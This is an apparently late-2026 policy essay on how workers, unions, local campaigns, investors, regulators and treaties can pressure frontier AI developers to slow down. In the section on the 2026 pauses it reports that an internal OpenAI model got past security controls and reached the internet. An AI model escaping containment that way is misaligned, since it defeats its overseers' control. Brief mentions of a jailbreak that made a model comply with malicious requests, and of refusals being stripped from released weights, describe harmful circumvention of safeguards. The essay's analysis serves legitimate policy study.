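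David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier developers altogether.

Whether that is good advice probably depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, so if his departure had any effect, it slowed Anthropic slightly. Robinson's job was to tell the public about risks. When someone like him leaves, the company may build just as fast and have one fewer critic.

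The economist Albert Hirschman described this trap in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, and those who remain complain less. Suppose ten people advise on releases, and six of them usually favour more testing. If three of the six resign in protest and the company replaces them with optimists, only three of the ten advisers will usually favour more testing. Resigning makes more sense for an adviser whom managers already ignore, or who knows something the public should hear.

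A threat to leave is much stronger when many employees make it together. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision to fire Sam Altman that way in 2023, but Microsoft had offered them jobs and they had a share sale to protect. Researchers who threatened to leave unless their company slowed down would have no such offer, and they would be asking colleagues to lose money.

How much money a colleague has at stake depends on when they joined. Imagine two engineers at Anthropic. One joined early and has earned the right to buy 100,000 shares at $2.91 each, which is worth $8 million at the listing price of $83. The other joined this year and will receive 20,000 shares, worth $1.7 million, in equal parts over four years. If a delayed model lowers the share price by $20, each loses about a quarter of the value. But the first engineer can resign without forfeiting anything, while the second would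 forfeit about $1.2 million at the listing price by leaving after one year. The first engineer can better afford to protest, but has also had longer to leave and has stayed. Coxon gave up his equity when he left.

### Permission to speak

Companies can also penalise workers financially for criticising them. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' shares if they didn't promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the revelation.

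Google DeepMind had something similar in its employment contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work. She then published a clause that banned staff from ever criticising the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how her former colleagues grew more frustrated with the restrictions. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it doesn't apply the ban to former employees and has removed it from new contracts. By December it was considering changing older contracts too. Liguori's resignation seems to have won her colleagues more freedom to speak, though the military contracts continued.

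California's SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

But this part of the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't protect public statements. Coxon, who trained models and took his complaint to social media, would probably have met neither condition. British law covers more kinds of worker. It cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from reporting serious wrongdoing to the proper body, so DeepMind's clause could never have blocked a report of a crime, but the clause could still have frightened a former researcher out of telling a newspaper that the company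 was reckless. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

All these laws concern secrets and wrongdoing, which leaves out most of the recent protests. The Pentagon deal was lawful, and the race between the companies is public knowledge.

### Screenwriters, actors and reporters

Workers whose employers buy AI have won the most detailed rules, and Hollywood has the best-known ones. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118. The writers feared that a studio would have a chatbot produce a bad first draft and then pay a person the lower fee for rewriting it. Their contract blocks this, because AI text doesn't count as source material and can't reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios can't force writers to use AI and must tell them when they hand them AI-generated text. Writers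 may use AI if the studio agrees.

The actors' contract requires consent and payment before a studio creates a digital copy of a performer. If a studio wants a wholly artificial character in place of an actor, it has to notify the union and offer to bargain.

The major studios all signed the same terms, so none lost business to another by obeying them, though they could still lose it to foreign films or people who make videos at home. The terms last only as long as the contracts, which ran about three years and came up for renewal in 2026. A union's strength at each renewal depends on how good AI has become. If a studio could fill half its schedule with acceptable AI scripts, a writers' strike would cost it roughly half as much.

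Enforcement requires somebody to notice a violation. A writer can't easily tell whether a producer's notes came from a chatbot, but violations are easier to notice when the employer publishes the AI's output. Politico's contract with its journalists required 60 days' notice before the company introduced AI that significantly affected their work, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 the company published AI summaries of political events without following those rules, starting with the Democratic convention, and it later offered subscribers an AI tool that wrote reports. The union complained and an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract, but the ruling came in November 2025, more than a year after the first summaries appeared.

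All these rules bind the company that uses the AI, not the one that builds it. The writers' contract left open whether anyone may train AI on their scripts, and the union couldn't have bargained over that with OpenAI, which wasn't part of the negotiations. Developers might design different products if enough customers had contracts like these. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so few customers have them.

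Whether unions hold back new technology more generally seems to depend on the country. Bradley, Kim and Tian (2017) compared American companies where a union had narrowly won a vote with those where it had narrowly lost. The two groups should have been almost identical beforehand. Three years after the vote, a union win had reduced companies' patents by 8.7%. In Germany, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) looked at companies that had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. These companies invested more in equipment and buildings than similar ones without worker directors.

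One possible reason is that workers with a third of the seats can see the plans and argue about them, but can't block them. American unions mostly bargain over pay after the company has invested, so managers may invest less, expecting the union to claim part of the return. If the American result held at a frontier developer, a union would slow research a little, which some safety researchers would welcome. But patent counts don't measure whether the remaining research was safer.

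### Data workers in Kenya

People usually have to read and label thousands of descriptions of murder or child abuse before a chatbot can learn to avoid them. In 2021 OpenAI gave some of this work to Sama, an American outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi. *Time* magazine found in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Doubling the $2 wage would have added 16% to the hourly price, or about $32,000 across contracts worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI now spends $32,000 in 12 seconds, so it could have afforded better wages, but the labellers had no way to demand them.

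Sama's staff also moderated Facebook for its owner, Meta. Daniel Motaung, a moderator from South Africa, tried to organise his colleagues in 2019 and lost his job. He sued both companies in 2022. In early 2023 Sama gave up content moderation and announced about 260 redundancies. In response, 184 moderators went to court over their dismissal. They also accused Meta's new contractor of refusing to hire anyone who had worked at Sama. In May 2023 more than 150 workers from several outsourcing companies voted in Nairobi to form a union of content moderators.

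In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, even though Meta insisted that it had never employed them. By the end of that year doctors had diagnosed more than 140 of them with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, but no court had made a final award of damages. Kenya's president, William Ruto, promised outsourcing companies a change in the law that would protect them from such lawsuits.

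Meta's moderation work had by then moved to other places, including Ghana, where moderators soon described similar trauma and low pay. Moving the work is cheap because a new office needs little more than computers and people who speak the right languages. If workers win in court in one country, the client can therefore respond by moving the jobs to another, unless it is liable wherever the work is done. The Kenyan ruling is a step towards such liability, but it doesn't bind Ghanaian courts.

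AI is also taking over some of the labelling. In 2025 GlobalLogic, which supplied people to rate answers from Google's AI products, laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some said the company was using their ratings to train a system that would replace them. Raters follow the developer's instructions, so they have little say in how a model behaves. They see its worst answers before almost anyone else, but SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors.

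## Public campaigns and the industry's political spending

A data centre is much harder to move than an office of content moderators. It needs a large site, a lot of electricity and often a lot of water, and the people who live nearby have some say over all three.

Employees pressure a developer by withholding work. Most campaigners have no work to withhold, so they have to persuade someone else the company depends on, such as a council, a customer, an investor or a legislator. A campaign can delay a project, make it more expensive, take away customers or damage a company's reputation. It can also bring about a new law, which, unlike the other outcomes, binds the company's competitors too.

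### A veto over land and power

A company usually needs a local council's approval to build a data centre on land zoned for farming or housing. It may also need a water connection, an air-pollution permit for its backup generators, and a power contract that state regulators accept. Any one refusal can stop the project at that site, unless the company wins in court.

Voters can also overrule their council. On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned all data centres. One of the five was Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data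 centre. Its voters also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

Some measures will last longer than others. Several in Illinois were only advisory, but Edgewater, Florida, wrote its ban into the city charter. A future council probably couldn't repeal it without another public vote, though the state might override it.

A local ban applies to only one town, so a developer can look for a site in another. Suppose a company has ten possible sites, each in a different town, and each town has an 80% chance of refusing. If the towns decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The company will probably get its data centre, but finding a town that agrees may delay it by a year.

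### Cancelled, moved or made dearer

Relae, which tracks these disputes, has the latest count. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that opposition stopped 16 American data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

Earlier figures come from another tracker, Data Center Watch, and appear in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

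| Period | What the tracker counted | Projects | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years covered by Data Center Watch's early summary | Blocked | | $18bn |
| The same two years | Delayed | | $46bn |
| 2025 | Blocked or delayed | | $156bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 (Relae) | Stopped | 16 | $64bn |

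The last row leaves out delays, so it doesn't show that opposition weakened after the spring. Delays can make up most of the total. They accounted for 72% of the value in the early summary, which counted them separately.

Even a stopped project may reappear somewhere else. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. About three months later the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centres. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large project. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer carried on outside the city limits with a cooling system that needed much less water.

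Neither tracker's totals show how much computing power the industry permanently lost. Developers' plans suggest the loss was small. Opponents blocked or delayed about $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, yet OpenAI raised its compute target by more than 40% between February and July.

The evidence that opposition raises costs is better. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover what its data centres cost the grid, and to stop asking towns for property-tax reductions. A shortage of approved sites may also help explain why Anthropic pays so much for compute at short notice, though a chip shortage would have the same effect.

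### From towns to states

A statewide moratorium, or temporary ban, stops a company from avoiding a local ban by moving to the next town. Texas has gone furthest among the big data-centre states. In September its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. He still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed him for the speed of construction. She campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

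Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause. For the first time since 1996, Georgia's Democrats won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

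A halt to new permits has less effect on projects that already have permits. One of the sites under construction in Texas is a 6,400-megawatt project meant mostly for Anthropic, though a project that large may need more permits before it is finished.

A national moratorium would also prevent developers from moving projects between states. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect safety, workers, communities and the environment. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and it will lapse in early January along with Sanders's wealth-fund bill. Democrats will control the next Congress, and McLaren's outlet, Planetizen, reports that some of their leading House members want a national moratorium. But President Trump could veto one, and overriding him would take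 a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Boycotts, shareholders and a public rebuke

Customers can act faster than legislators. After OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. The research company Sensor Tower found that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day, and Anthropic's Claude went to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. OpenAI renegotiated parts of the contract, though its employees were also protesting, so the boycott wasn't the only pressure on the company.

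The lasting financial damage seems to have been small. If a million people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year, OpenAI would lose $240 million, or 0.6% of its annual revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Its revenue grew by almost half between the second and third quarters. A boycott sends customers to a competitor, so it can reward the developer that behaves better but can't slow the whole industry.

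Shareholders can propose resolutions at a listed company's annual meeting. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a trade-union federation, proposed that Apple report on how it used AI and on its ethical guidelines. The resolution won 37.5% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43%. Both failed, and most such resolutions only advise the board even when they pass.

Shareholders have even less chance of passing a resolution at the frontier developers. At Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company, the founders have enough votes to defeat any they oppose. OpenAI has no public shareholders yet.

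A campaign can also attack a company's reputation. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

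Anthropic's shares began trading the next day and rose, so the statement had no obvious effect on investors. It might matter more to researchers choosing an employer, or to legislators who regard Anthropic as the careful developer, but nobody can measure that after less than three weeks. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and they would probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

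### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors also campaign. Much of their election money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections but can't give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI takes in that much in about 17 hours.

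The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides the states' AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Meta has its own committees for state elections, with a planned budget of $65 million that is not included in the $79 million.

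The results below come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1m against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15m for him | Bores came second |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: $4.8m for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
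| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1m for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District, House | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Bores, who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat may not be much of a warning to other legislators. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI was also active in Ohio, where voters opposed data centres in all 21 local votes. By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

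These defeats don't prove that the money had no effect, because Democrats did well across the country and Graham might have lost by more without it. High success rates don't prove that spending works, either. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which told reporters that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

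Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. That money could hardly change who won, but it may have earned some goodwill from people certain to be in Congress.

The industry's lobbying has a better record than its election spending. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta about $26 million on all subjects. In the states, industry pressure helped weaken California's safety law and remove an audit requirement from New York's. Few voters follow negotiations over an audit clause, which are much less noticeable than a data centre would be to residents of Piqua.

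### Popular, but rarely decisive

In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters opposed having a new data centre built near them. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby.

How much voters care is less clear. In the NBC poll, 56% rated AI and data centres as at least a major factor in choosing a candidate for Congress. But voters can name many major factors, and AI ranks lower when pollsters compare issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that voters ranked the economy first, and *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a poll in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Most Republicans who objected to data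 centres still voted Republican, so their party could ignore their objections without losing many of their votes.

The two concerns overlap when people blame data centres for their electricity bills. That helps campaigners win local votes but does less for AI safety. Someone who votes against a data centre because of noise or water may have no opinion about whether a developer should test its models for deception. A quieter data centre that uses less water may satisfy that voter.

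### Whom a moratorium serves

Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who want to steer AI rather than slow it, object to moratoria for a related reason. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, they argue that halting new data centres fails to address the social problems that govern how AI develops. During a moratorium, a clinic could still use existing data centres to replace its doctors with an AI assistant.

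A shortage of computing power might even make things worse. Developers would sell what they had to whoever paid most, and an employer that saves a $50,000 salary by using AI can outbid a school that wants an AI tutor. Companies that already own many data centres would also gain an advantage over newcomers.

Supporters of moratoria can reply that delay gives the public bargaining power. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $300 million a year, and a state's conditions would reduce that by $100 million. Without a moratorium, the owner has no reason to accept the conditions. If the state bans construction until they become law, accepting them is worth $200 million a year to the owner. Texas's legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so if companies helped to defeat a bill setting such conditions in 2027, they might have to wait until 2029 for another.

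The reply is sound but incomplete. Microsoft's promises suggest that companies do make concessions, but the public gets only the protections it negotiates. Hinojosa's conditions would protect Texans' water and electricity bills but would not stop the clinic from dismissing its doctors. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would require more, including safeguards for workers and for safety. A state could also require more by refusing permits unless the developers renting the machines let independent experts test their models, and a company that needed the site might agree.

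## Whether a lever holds when rivals do not change

A company that dislikes one state's conditions can build somewhere else, and if it accepts them, a rival with fewer conditions may take its customers. This is leakage, the movement of a restrained activity to companies or countries that are not restrained. Climate economists measure it as a share:

L = increase elsewhere / reduction at home

If a carbon tax makes a country's steelworks emit 100 tonnes less and foreign steelworks emit 14 tonnes more, L is 14% and world emissions fall by 86 tonnes. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies of climate policy, most of them simulations, and found an average L of about 14%. So a country that acts alone to cut pollution usually still reduces the world total.

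In AI, L could take almost any value. If L is 0%, one developer's restraint reduces the total by the full amount, while at 100% it changes only who leads. L could exceed 100% if customers left a careful developer for a careless one that then grew faster. It could also be negative if rivals had been copying the careful developer, because they would slow down too.

Much of the effect of one developer's restraint depends on what happens to its chips. If Anthropic cancelled a training run and gave up the rented machines, OpenAI could rent them, and while chips are scarce, rivals would make up for nearly all of the cancelled training. If Anthropic instead used the machines to answer customers' questions, its rivals would gain nothing and might lose some business.

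How much a company can achieve by acting alone also depends on the kind of harm. When OpenAI fixes a fault that lets its agents escape from a test, other companies' agents don't become more likely to escape, so the benefit isn't offset elsewhere. The benefit of refusing to help a fraudster can be offset, because the fraudster can try another company's model.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. In effect, it thought L was close to or above 100%.

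In November the company slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main aims were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision.

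Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half its lead. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project estimates the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

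The estimate is so low because the group assumes that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still test ideas with the AI they already have, and the January run can use whatever they discover. A rough calculation, without the group's simulations, gives a similar answer. If the delayed model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would lose Anthropic about two and a half days of progress. Lifland thinks the simulated figure is slightly too low.

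A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Most of the estimates below come from Lifland. The last comes from Larsen and Dean, who belong to the same group as Lifland, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

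| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15% cap on the compute used for capability research | About a year |

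Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first pacing proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

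Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was just between training runs. The company has begun working with outside evaluators whose access is similar to employees', and these evaluators might be able to tell.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on news of the six-week delay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. Investors may have thought six weeks was short, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that shareholders punish every delay.

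OpenAI's pauses were shorter. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and from 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the second pause came after an internal model got past security controls and reached the internet.

The eleven-day interruption can hardly have affected when superintelligence arrives, but OpenAI used it to add safety precautions. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These precautions remain useful however fast its rivals develop AI.

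### China and the profit motive

Competition among AI developers in China is hard to explain by profit alone, because the state has much more power over companies there and they compete hard anyway. The developers do have investors. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot has raised money from Alibaba and Tencent, and Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Local government funds have also bought stakes in some developers, and a national plan from August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027.

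Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals, partly because of US export controls, and far less capital. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says they have responded by concentrating on efficiency. Releasing model weights suits them because a company that can't afford to serve hundreds of millions of users can let other people run its model. The Chinese state also gains influence abroad from these releases.

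The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as following one or two years behind and putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. According to the post, Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. State rivalry can therefore push a country towards using AI widely instead of building the most powerful model. But Amodei thinks Chinese models are usually only 6 to 12 months behind, so some developers are staying closer than the strategy requires.

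China's rules are stricter than America's in some ways. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government. The official standard lists 31 risks, including subversion and discrimination, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95% on test questions that a model should refuse. Labels on AI-made content became compulsory in September 2025. That December, the internet regulator proposed rules for companion chatbots that would ban emotional manipulation, require reminders to take a break after two hours, and require a person to take over when a user talks about suicide.

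These rules mostly cover services for the public. A company that trains a powerful model for its own research has no comparable duty to prevent loss of control, although voluntary government guidance from September 2025 discusses that risk.

The evidence on safety practice is mixed:

- In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published grades from a panel of experts. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or D−, but so did Meta and xAI.
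- In September 2025 an American government centre tried a common trick for getting round safeguards. A DeepSeek model then complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre has an interest in American success, but that is a very large gap.
- In October 2026 Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Users can strip out a model's refusals once they have the weights, but they can't so easily restore knowledge it never learned.

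Chinese developers need customers and investors too, so China doesn't show what would happen without profit. Its government got political obedience from every developer at once without destroying the industry, but it has demanded much less about loss of control, so a strong state isn't enough. Meta and xAI scored about as badly as the Chinese developers, which suggests that nationality explains less than a company's own priorities.

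### If America stopped alone

How much American restraint would affect AI development in China depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. One form of reliance is distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations said this gives the copier a significant part of the training process at almost no cost.

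Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States leads China by four to eight months. They think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distillation and from American research. If the lead is six months, this means Chinese developers would move at half the American speed once they had nothing to copy. For the first year the world's best model would hardly improve, so Chinese development would undo little of the restraint. After that, China would lead and the halt would no longer hold back the frontier.

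*America First*, a Substack essay, goes further and suggests that American restraint alone might be nearly as effective as a global agreement, though its author calls this speculation. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That share shows they are capable, but it is little evidence of how they trained a particular model. American developers also have a commercial reason to blame distillation, because stopping it would hurt their cheapest competitors.

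A year is probably the right order of magnitude, but the estimate comes from people who want a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues add that racing could leave America with a smaller lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so the faster they build something dangerous, the sooner a rival may steal it.

American politicians mostly draw the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, says the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. Lobbyists used the same argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The rivalry is real, but it also gives companies that don't want to be audited a convenient argument against regulation.

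### Would armies build it anyway?

If commercial AI had never existed, armies would have needed far more than a few extra years to build the same dangerous systems, although defenders of private AI companies sometimes argue otherwise. The American defence research agency spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993 without producing anything close to today's systems. The breakthrough of 2012 ran on graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games.

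Customers also pay much of the cost of the AI race. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in 2026, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. That is about a sixth of what it costs to run OpenAI for a year, and a military would have no subscription revenue to help cover such a cost.

The argument would be stronger if profit disappeared tomorrow, because the chips, the methods and the researchers already exist. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States. A government that thought AI would decide the next war could find $84 billion a year to spend on it.

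Governments don't build every weapon they can. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and three years later signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. So governments might restrain themselves, but not reliably unless they can check on each other.

Even if the claim is right, a few years would be valuable. In Gan's model, the common rule removes most of the risk of catastrophe by adding just over four years.

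### Common rules for American developers

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control how fast AI advances. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic praised the idea of coordination, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that neither company formally paused in response.

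The government's first response was a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed in September to terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company can leave such an accord as easily as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

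A law would hold better. Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block dangerous training and releases. He says federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and should leave victims' right to sue intact. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports both of these positions.

Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting how developers use their computing power. A company might have to spend at least 70% of it on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share. If it used that share to make its models more capable, it would bear the whole cost while its rivals got the results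 free, which would reduce the profit from cheating.

It also applies equally to everyone. A regulator that judges each developer's safety case can more easily punish a company that the government dislikes, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that this might happen.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a set level until they could monitor AI well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but warn that developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z might predict ordinary text poorly and still be extremely capable.

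### A truce or a break-up?

Developers might agree on limits without waiting for Congress, but antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold back their next models could look like one. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

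The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement under antitrust law, though private parties could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers more protection for government-sponsored agreements, and officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption for AI safety.

Any permission for AI companies to make a safety pact should cover testing and limits on capability research, but exclude prices and wages. Otherwise the companies could use the pact to charge customers more. A government official could attend the meetings, and the permission could expire unless the government renewed it.

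Breaking up the largest developers would make a truce harder, because more companies would have to agree, and Gan's model suggests it would also make the race more dangerous. Separating a developer from its app store or search engine would avoid both problems, because it wouldn't create another company training frontier models.

### Chips and treaties

American law can't bind developers in China, but the United States and its allies control much of the equipment for making advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Anthropic argues that stopping chip smuggling and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei backs three bills to tighten chip controls, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends tighter controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment.

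A longer lead makes it safer for the leader to show restraint, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If American developers used the extra year to race one another, the controls would have done nothing for safety. The controls also work only for a limited time. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, expects China to reach advanced AI within a few years anyway.

Profit also creates pressure to loosen the export controls. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells to China, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of one of its more powerful chips in return for 25% of the revenue. That gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

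Only an international agreement could hold for much longer than a year. Lifland and colleagues think one could provide years, perhaps decades, of extra time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's most ambitious version of such an agreement, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. So far the United States and China have agreed only on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

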